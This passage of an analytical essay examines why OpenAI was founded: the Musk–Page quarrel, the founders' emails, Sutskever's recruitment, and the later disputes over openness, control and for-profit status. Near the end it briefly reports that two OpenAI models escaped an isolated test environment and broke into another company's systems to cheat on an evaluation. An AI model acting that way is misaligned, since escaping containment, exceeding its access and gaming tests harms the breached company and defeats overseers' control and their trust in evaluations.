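Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement." It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman hoped Musk would visit about once a month, but said public support alone would help with recruiting. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

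"I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," Musk told the jury, according to Reuters, adding that he had taught them everything he knew and provided all of the initial funding. His claim to the idea is hard to reconcile with Altman's May email, which does not mention an earlier suggestion from Musk. Musk's lukewarm reply also does not read as if he were hearing his own plan repeated.

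The emails are an incomplete record. In June Altman mentioned a "regulation letter" that he and Musk had evidently discussed elsewhere, and Fortune (2026) reports that they spent weeks talking about their fears before founding OpenAI. Musk may have suggested a laboratory in an unrecorded conversation. But if the quarrel with Page took place in July, as most of the evidence indicates, it was not the source of the idea.

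### From the party to the launch

Musk next met Page on 14 August, when Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and the investor Reid Hoffman, who later helped fund OpenAI, also attended. Isaacson presents Musk's disappointment with the board as the reason he began looking for ways to counter Google, but Musk had agreed to Altman's plan for a competitor seven weeks earlier. None of the accounts says whether Page or Hassabis knew about the plan.

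The dinner that brought the founders together was held at about the same time, in a private room at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Metz and colleagues put it a few weeks after the party, and Brockman dates it to August in a later blog post. Isaacson places it in neighboring Palo Alto. Brockman, Sutskever and a handful of others joined Musk and Altman. Brockman writes that each guest arrived with his own ideas, but that Musk and Altman already had "a crisp vision" of a safe-AI project for humanity's benefit. That fits the emails, which show that the two had agreed on a plan in June.

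Brockman testified that Musk arrived an hour late to a dinner about AI with Altman (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). The first question he remembered hearing Musk ask there was probably "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* quotes Brockman as calling Musk "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. If Page's insult had just persuaded Musk to start a laboratory, one might have expected him to mention Page. Brockman was a defendant with a fortune at stake, but this detail did little to help his defence, and Musk's emails about DeepMind support it.

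Musk did not decide how far to commit himself until the autumn. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an October exchange, three months after the party, in which Altman proposed starting with a $100 million commitment. Musk wanted to discuss governance first, because he did not want to pay for a project that might later take "the wrong direction."

By late November Musk had become much more enthusiastic. He praised the team, offered to share data from Tesla's cars with the laboratory, and wrote that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement." On 22 November he told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He said they should announce $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

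The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well."

This is the order of events if the quarrel took place on the date Tegmark gives:

| Date | Event | Time from the party |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hassabis warns Musk about AI, and Musk invests in DeepMind | About three years before |
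| Late 2013 | Musk tries to stop Google from buying DeepMind | About a year and a half before |
| August to October 2014 | Musk warns the public about AI | 9 to 11 months before |
| January 2015 | Musk pledges $10 million for safety research | Six months before |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a laboratory | 54 days before |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan | 24 days before |
| 18 July 2015 | Page calls Musk a speciesist at the party | |
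| 14 August 2015 | DeepMind's ethics board meets at SpaceX | 27 days after |
| August 2015 | The founders have dinner at the Rosewood | A few weeks after |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk offers to cover any gap in $1 billion of funding | 127 days after |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI launches | 146 days after |

### Which meaning fits the dates

If Page insulted Musk at the party in July 2015, the insult cannot have been the only reason for founding OpenAI, because Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan. Musk's amended complaint says that he agreed in June to fund it.

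If Isaacson's date of 2013 is right, the insult came before Altman's email, but the gap is long. Musk's birthday is in late June, so almost two years would have passed before the email and nearly two and a half before the launch. In the meantime Musk tried to block the DeepMind sale, campaigned in public and gave money to researchers, but there is no sign that he tried to start a laboratory until Altman suggested one. An insult in 2013 might have added to his distrust of Page, which would make it one cause among several.

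Musk's best reply would be that Page also used the word before May 2015, during one of their undated evenings in Palo Alto. The dates would then not rule out a connection, but Musk would still have to explain why the first known proposal came from Altman, who isn't reported to have attended any of those evenings.

It is more plausible that the insult gave a last push, at least to Musk himself. In June he had agreed to a plan that required little of him beyond a seat on the board and perhaps a monthly visit. By November he was offering to underwrite $1 billion and telling Altman that he couldn't be "lukewarm about this." A public quarrel with the head of Google might have helped raise his commitment.

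But no surviving message from the period singles out the quarrel as the cause, and other events in those months could explain the change just as well. The ethics board disappointed him within four weeks of the party. He also met the people who wanted to join the laboratory, and he began the November email promising his time by expressing his admiration for them. Metz and colleagues report that he was still angry about losing DeepMind, and they give that as a motive alongside his disagreement with Page.

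The 2015 emails in the compilation do not mention Page. Musk and Altman name Google, Facebook and DeepMind as rivals. When Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", he said he wanted the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", an allusion to *The Lord of the Rings*. Facebook's inclusion among the rivals is hard to explain if the story starts with Page. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing evidence submitted before the trial, also reported that Musk and Altman wanted to be more responsible than both Google and Facebook.

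One of Musk's remarks relates more closely to the argument with Page. Altman had suggested naming the laboratory after the computer scientist Alan Turing. Musk liked the idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, which assesses whether a machine can pass for a person, because "that sounds too much like we are replacing humans." He may have been thinking of what Page had said four months earlier, or equally of publicity, since many people would dislike a laboratory that set out to replace them.

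Musk gave his reason for founding OpenAI in a private email in April 2016, when the events were recent and he was not in a lawsuit over them. Zuckerberg had called his fears about AI "hysterical", and a reporter wanted a response. Musk told his chief of staff, Sam Teller, that it was wise to be cautious and make sure the power of AI was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person." He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He knew the email might be published, so he had a reason to leave out a quarrel with Page, a former friend. There was even more reason for tact in the launch publicity the previous December. *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) describes a plan to fund widely shared, non-commercial research and does not mention Page.

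But Musk also wrote about DeepMind in messages sent only to colleagues, where he could be blunt about Google. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy."

The evidence therefore best supports reading Musk's courtroom statement as a summary. He had feared advanced AI since 2012 and Google's control of it since 2013. Page's attitude was part of that fear, as Musk explained in November 2023 in remarks quoted by Fortune. He said that Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and practically unlimited money, and that the man in charge did not care about safety. His explanation depends on Google's power as well as Page's opinions.

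The quarrel may still have strengthened Musk's resolve in the second half of 2015. He is the best witness to his own motives, but he described them eleven years later, in a lawsuit where his case was stronger if OpenAI had begun as his personal mission.

### What the other founders wanted

Musk's account also leaves out OpenAI's other founders. Altman had written on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his May email, he argued against letting Google build it first, but he did not mention Page's morals, and his argument did not depend on them.

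The email is weaker evidence of what Altman privately wanted. He was writing to a rich man whose fears were well known, and Musk's lawyers later argued that Altman had exploited those fears. He was also ambitious, and wrote that he thought he could recruit many of the field's top 50 or so people. Even if he was flattering Musk, Altman was the one who put the plan in writing, and he did so before the party.

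Brockman had been thinking along similar lines. He testified that when he was leaving Stripe, a payments company, he told Altman he was thinking about "doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. In his blog post he recalls looking for a problem that mattered more to him than his own role in solving it. While drafting the launch announcement in November 2015, he wrote to Musk that he wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company." Musk's lawyers quoted a less idealistic journal entry to the jury, in which Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. He wrote it in August 2017, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI changed than of why he joined.

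Sutskever's motives in 2015 are harder to establish because the published emails contain little from him before the launch. In September 2017, he and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and used that fear to argue against giving Musk too much control. The statement seems sincere, but they wrote it to Musk during a hostile negotiation in which they were refusing him. They also again named Hassabis as the threat, whereas Musk's testimony would suggest Page.

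According to Myrow's radio report *Sam Altman's testimony begins in Musk trial* (2026), both legal teams accepted that the founders saw themselves in an urgent race to build a counterbalance to Google, so that no single company would end up with AGI. The two sides disagreed about almost everything else, so they had little reason to invent a shared account, although this one made both look public-spirited. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) gives a less noble motive, saying that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis did.

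### Whether OpenAI would have existed without Musk

Altman and Brockman would probably have started some kind of AI laboratory without Musk. Both wanted to work on AI, and Altman had a building and the backing of a company. According to The Verge's *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026), they first planned the lab as a research arm of Y Combinator. Brockman's fundraising email to Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, listed Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston as donors alongside Musk.

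It is less certain whether the laboratory would have amounted to much. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that the attempt seemed hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's involvement made it seem less hopeless. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk pushed for a larger figure.

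The two sides also disagree about how much of the money OpenAI received came from Musk. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk supplied only 28 percent of the nonprofit's funding between 2015 and 2020. If Musk's $38 million was 28 percent of the funding, the total was about $136 million, which is close to the $133 million in OpenAI's tax filings.

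But the percentage understates Musk's importance at the start. He stopped his regular quarterly donations of $5 million in 2017, while Altman's figure covers the years up to 2020. Musk's share of the money in the first year and a half was therefore probably higher than 28 percent, and he may have given most of it. He also helped in ways other than donating. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised OpenAI one of the first.

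Musk's promise of $1 billion probably helped OpenAI most before anybody had to pay it. Researchers with secure, lucrative jobs at Google needed a reason to believe that a new nonprofit would last, and a famous billionaire had told its founders that he would make up any shortfall. Musk understood this, and told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent.

Even Altman, by then Musk's opponent in court, called him a "critical contributor" to OpenAI's early days and said he was still grateful, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Without Musk, the laboratory would probably have been smaller and more closely tied to Y Combinator, and it might not have survived its first competition with Google for staff.

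Removing only the quarrel changes much less. Musk would still have lost DeepMind, received Altman's emails and agreed to the plan. OpenAI depended on the insult only if he would otherwise have backed out during the autumn. This is possible, since "Agree on all" committed him to very little and he later withheld money when he was unhappy. But nothing he wrote that summer suggests he was about to back out.

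### Recruiting Ilya Sutskever

The founders' most important recruit was Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers. Brockman writes that they had been missing an "AI technical visionary." Sutskever had been at the Rosewood dinner in August, and by 20 November Altman was planning to put him on the board with himself and Musk, although Sutskever had not firmly agreed to leave Google.

Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever himself, while Page and Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. Brockman gave the jury a different account, Local News Matters reported. He said that he spoke with Sutskever several times, and that Sutskever would commit to leaving and then waver. As the launch approached, Brockman pressed him for a decision, and Sutskever agreed by text message at the last minute.

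The emails of 11 December support Brockman on the timing. At 11.30 that morning Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and that its people had been cornering researchers at an academic conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had given "a solid yes". At 12.15, with the announcement due at 1.30, Altman answered, "yes committed committed. just gave his word."

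They do not show who persuaded Sutskever. Musk had to ask Altman whether Sutskever had agreed, which suggests that someone else was handling the final conversation. But Musk also offered to phone anyone who was unsure and called recruitment his "absolute top priority". He may have persuaded Sutskever earlier, by phone or in person. More than one person could truthfully claim to have recruited Sutskever, especially since he kept changing his mind.

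Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year to stay at Google, according to Wang and WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Fortune (2023) puts his OpenAI salary at $1.9 million, with a large starting bonus. On those figures he gave up about two-thirds of his possible pay, though $1.9 million was far more than the $175,000 that OpenAI first offered most of its founding team. His stake in OpenAI more than made up for the lower pay, since he told the jury it was worth about $7 billion.

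Sutskever also had concerns about Musk's involvement. He had texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and that this could make the work "very stressful". Sutskever thought it would be hard to stop Musk because he would be paying for the laboratory.

### How the friendship ended

Musk says the hire ended his friendship with Page. He testified that after he recruited Sutskever, "Larry Page refused to speak to me ever again." He had told Isaacson three years earlier that Page felt betrayed. In November 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the friendship broke "over OpenAI" and that recruiting Sutskever was the key moment.

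Metz and colleagues write instead that the two men stopped speaking soon after the July party. Sutskever finally agreed to join OpenAI almost five months after that party. The accounts may describe different stages of the same break, with the two men avoiding each other after the party and Page cutting off contact when he learned what Musk was doing. Page could have learned this before December. Sutskever was meeting OpenAI's founders in August, and if Page was trying to keep him, he may well have heard during the autumn who was recruiting him.

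Musk's version is better supported in one respect, because he was one of the two people involved and has told it consistently, while the Times does not say who told its reporters that the silence began after the party. But his version fits badly with his explanation of why OpenAI exists. If Page ended the friendship over Sutskever, it had survived the insult, at least in some form, until OpenAI broke it. And if Musk lost the friendship by hiring away Page's best researcher, he might prefer to remember that Page had insulted him first.

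When he spoke to Fridman, Musk seemed to regret losing the friendship. "I'd like to be friends with Larry again," he said. He also softened his complaint that Page did not care about AI safety, adding "or at least at the time he didn't."

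## Why the answer to Google was an open-source nonprofit, and how that worked out

Musk believed Page was careless about AI, but he could have responded just by funding safety research and warning politicians, both of which he says he did in 2015. Building a rival laboratory made sense only if somebody was going to develop AGI anyway, as Altman had argued to him that May.

Musk told CNBC in 2023 that he chose the laboratory's form by asking himself what the opposite of Google would be. Google was closed and ran for profit, so the answer was an open-source nonprofit, which would publish its work for anyone to use, study and change. But reversing those features helps only if they were part of the problem, so openness and nonprofit status each need their own defence.

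### The case for a counterweight

The case for a second laboratory was about talent. Thier quotes Musk saying that Google's DeepMind had controlled "like, three-quarters of all AI talent", and that OpenAI turned a "unipolar world" into a bipolar one. If one company employs most of the people who can build advanced AI, it can decide alone how careful to be. Musk told Isaacson he had told Page that a "countervailing force" would not have been necessary if Page had been less cavalier about safety.

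Musk's figure is probably too high. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy put Google's share of all research at about a third, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Papers are a crude measure of talent, and Google may have been further ahead in 2015, but this looks more like a large lead than a monopoly.

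The argument for a nonprofit was that the pursuit of profit tempts a company to release products early and skimp on safety. Three days before the launch, Musk drafted an opening for the announcement that described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns." But a nonprofit can still rush because it wants to win. Two months after the launch, Musk asked the staff for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

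Open source was supposed to stop any one party from having AI to itself. Musk's draft said OpenAI would spread AI "as broadly as possible as an extension of all individual human wills". Brockman explained to a magazine's fact checker in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. That works for dangers people can defend against as fast as others can create them, but not if AI helps someone make a virus that spreads before anybody has a vaccine.

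Critics usually object that a second laboratory makes everyone hurry, but it may also do little about carelessness. Suppose, with invented figures, that Google alone would have had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful rival would have a 5 percent chance. If both build AGI and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24 percent. The careful rival therefore raises the overall risk unless competition brings Google's own risk below about 16 percent, or the rival finishes first and can somehow make Google's attempt harmless.

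A counterweight is a better answer to a different danger, that one company might build a perfectly working AGI and use it to dominate everyone else. The founders worried about both dangers and often wrote as if one laboratory could handle both.

### How OpenAI became less open

The founders never planned to publish everything. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

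On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his colleagues a letter from someone whose name is redacted in the published version. The writer had seen Musk and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews and warned that their approach was "actually very dangerous". The letter linked to a post by Scott Alexander called "Should AI Be Open?"

Sutskever replied within the hour, summarizing the argument. It concerns a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves too fast for anyone to react. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI first.

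He did not dispute this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had never expected the company to give AGI away. The main text of its post ends the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. That remark makes OpenAI's early openness look more like a way to attract researchers than a principle.

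A one-word reply to an email containing several claims would be weak evidence on its own, but Musk approved the same idea at least twice more. In March 2016 he wrote "Sounds good" to Brockman's draft answers for the fact checker, which said that giving away all research might not be the best approach in the long term. In April 2018 he wrote "Sounds fine" to a draft of OpenAI's charter, which said OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The emails support Savitt's statement to the jury, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that there was no record of any promise to open-source everything.

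Musk has a better complaint about OpenAI's reasons for publishing less. He had agreed that OpenAI could publish less for the sake of safety, and OpenAI cited safety in 2019 when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for several months. But when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and design secret and cited competition as well as safety. Nobody in the 2016 exchange had mentioned protecting a business. In 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run, but it has kept its best ones closed.

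Musk's own company, xAI, has done much the same. It has released older versions of its chatbot, Grok, as open source. When Savitt asked whether the advanced versions were open source too, Musk said, "No, but it will," according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

In another email in January 2018, Karpathy pointed out that openness also conflicted with the aim of offsetting Google. A lab that published its research but could not compete seriously might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right".

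Advanced AI has spread beyond a few American companies anyway. In July 2026, Musk told The Economist in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, was "getting quite close" to Anthropic's Fable, which he considered the smartest model available.

### Musk's doubts about the nonprofit form

Musk questioned the nonprofit structure before OpenAI existed. Altman had proposed paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus shares in Y Combinator's start-ups. On 20 November 2015 Musk replied that this muddied their incentives, and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American company.) The email shows that he was willing to consider other structures. OpenAI (2024) put it first in a timeline used to argue that he had always wanted a for-profit, but it is weak evidence for that, because Musk wrote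 only "probably" and was drafting an announcement for a nonprofit less than three weeks later.

When Savitt asked about these emails at the trial, Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me essentially." Ortutay reports that the judge then asked him whether OpenAI was formed as a nonprofit in December 2015, and he said yes.

At first Musk guarded OpenAI's independence. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's AI tools. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel "nauseous". He agreed only after Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and let either side leave at any time.

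The need for computers soon strained the nonprofit structure. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, but the founders expected to raise far less than that in donations.

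Musk seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Brockman met him on 13 July and wrote to Shivon Zilis that evening that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". This is second-hand, but Zilis acted as Musk's link to OpenAI, so Brockman had little reason to invent it. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

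### The fight over control in 2017

Over the next six weeks the founders negotiated terms for a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, control the board at first and own between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, which OpenAI describes as its proposed future structure.

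Brockman and Sutskever were ready to accept much of this. Zilis's notes from late August suggest that they would have given Musk nearly full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. In return, they wanted an "ironclad" agreement that power would be shared after two or three years. Seven minutes after she sent the notes, Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

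Musk told the jury that his control would have faded as the company took on new shareholders, and an email he wrote on 13 September 2017 partly supports him. He wrote that he would appoint four of the first seven directors and "unequivocally have initial control", but that the board would grow to 12 or, more likely, 16 members, at which point his four appointees would make up a quarter of a 16-seat board.

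The same email weakens his case, because each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked any new director and kept his majority in place for as long as they backed him. He may well have meant to let the board expand, but nothing obliged him to.

Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary, Bloomberg Government reported. Quartz quotes Altman as saying that Musk "wanted to have long-term control". Altman told the jury this was because Musk did not trust other people with important decisions and had resolved to work only on ventures he controlled. Musk's explanation was that he was OpenAI's biggest backer and his stake should reflect that. This is a reasonable argument for owning a large share, but a weak one for controlling a technology that the founders thought nobody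 should control alone.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever refused. In the letter warning of an "AGI dictatorship", they told Musk he had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you." The letter is more persuasive because they also doubted Altman, asking him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation", and admitted that they had let the prospect of getting rich influence their own decisions.

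Musk answered nine minutes later that they should leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He would stop funding them until they committed to staying, because otherwise he would be "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for a start-up. He told the jury in almost the same words that he had been "a fool who created free funding" for a start-up, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*. Altman replied in 2017 that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it.

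Those assurances are among the best evidence for Musk's claim that his co-founders misled him. That year, Brockman wrote in his diary that if they were turning into a "b-corp" three months after committing to a nonprofit, "then it was a lie." The entry suggests that Brockman, at least, felt they had made a promise. Gonzalez Rogers cited it in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial.

But Musk himself had spent that summer trying to replace the nonprofit, and the company he registered in 2017 would almost certainly have become the main organization. Yet he told the jury that a for-profit could help a nonprofit but "can't become the main thing", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026).

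### Tesla, "0%" and the for-profit arm

The founders still needed money. By January 2018 they were considering an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. Some safety staff were worried about it, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google."

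Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would speed up Tesla's work on self-driving cars, and the cars would pay for AI research. Musk wrote that no other path "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. His plan for offsetting Google now depended on a profit-making company that he ran. In September, when Musk wanted to buy a chip company through Tesla, Sutskever had already objected that Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholder returns. OpenAI says Musk offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

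He left the board that February. On 26 December 2018 he wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and added, "I really hope I'm wrong." Altman testified that the email was "burned into my memory".

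OpenAI's later success doesn't prove this forecast wrong, because Musk had attached a condition, which OpenAI met by setting up a for-profit arm and taking Microsoft's money. He was probably right that donations could not have paid for a serious rival to Google. But his later complaint is weaker because he told the founders they needed billions of dollars a year and then sued them over how they raised it.

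Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI's for-profit arm in March 2019. The new company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Only a minority of its members could own a stake in the company, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Musk's only recorded response was to ask OpenAI to be explicit that he had "no financial interest" in the for-profit arm. He called it "a bait and switch" in October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion.

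The nonprofit's authority was tested most severely in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over what former members described to the jury as a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and candour. OpenAI's employees protested, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not uphold its decision once the staff, who had valuable shares, sided with him, so Musk's fear that the business would overpower the charity was reasonable.

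### xAI and Musk's second thoughts

Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models. Savitt asked Musk why he had not mentioned xAI when he signed. Musk said it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of signatures. In *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, Hagy (2023) noted that Musk and Altman both believed AI could wipe out humanity, and that each gave this as a reason to build it before the other.

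xAI was a second counterweight, this time to OpenAI and Microsoft as well as Google. It kept only one part of the 2015 plan, since it ran for profit and did not open its best models. It has also offset rather little. Musk acknowledged in court that xAI has a "very small market share" and is much smaller than OpenAI.

In July 2026, Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as "essentially a counterweight to Google" because Google had more or less a monopoly on AI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which he called the current leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he had not intended this. He said every path seemed to lead to acceleration, so he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

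Musk probably exaggerates his own part, since Altman might have started a laboratory without him, but OpenAI did make Google hurry. Google had built a chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had offered it only in limited trials, perhaps more to protect its search business and reputation than to protect humanity. Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google opened another chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google, which Musk considered reckless, had been slower to release a chatbot than the laboratory he helped found as a safer alternative.

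His conclusion that nobody could have stopped the acceleration is less convincing. If OpenAI sped up the race, then people's choices affected the pace, and he made another such choice when he joined the race with another company. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his decision to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests."

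### Whether Google's power was offset

The plan achieved the narrow aim of ending Google's dominance. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Google and two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which grew out of the laboratory Musk helped to start.

The result is still far from the widely distributed power that Musk described in 2016, as a few very rich companies now have the kind of lead he once feared a single company would have. OpenAI caught up by relying on Microsoft, and Google is a major investor in Anthropic, one of its rivals.

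Control by individuals has also persisted. When The Economist's editor asked whether one person should have so much power over SpaceX, Musk replied that Page and Brin control Alphabet in the same way. Both arrangements give founders the final say, but Page and Brin together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes, while Musk has more than 80 percent of SpaceX's. He said he needed this control to pursue projects, such as a Mars base, that would hurt short-term profits. Page could defend his control of Alphabet with much the same argument, which would not have reassured Musk in 2015.

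### Whether AI became safer

Competition could make AI safer if rivals check each other's work, as Musk proposed in July 2026. He wanted leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, to give competitors a week or two to test each new model before its release, and to tell governments if a developer ignored a serious danger. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to report them, though they also have an incentive to exaggerate. The system needs more than one advanced laboratory, which makes it one of the better safety arguments for having a counterweight.

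Little peer review between rival labs exists so far. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show each other unreleased models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that xAI is not a member, and that all four of these companies had released new models within a month. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation.

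The extra laboratories have also produced safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Developers still use later versions of this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. But it also made chatbots far more useful, which helped turn them into products and intensified the competition.

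Nobody can know what Google would have done without a rival. It might have moved more slowly, or it might have built something dangerous without outsiders being able to tell. There is fairly direct evidence that OpenAI sped up the race but only weak evidence that it made Google more careful, so the plan probably did more for competition than for safety.

OpenAI's charter had addressed this problem by committing OpenAI to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Musk told The Economist that everyone he had met at Anthropic seemed well-intentioned, and he considered the company the leader. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in December 2026.
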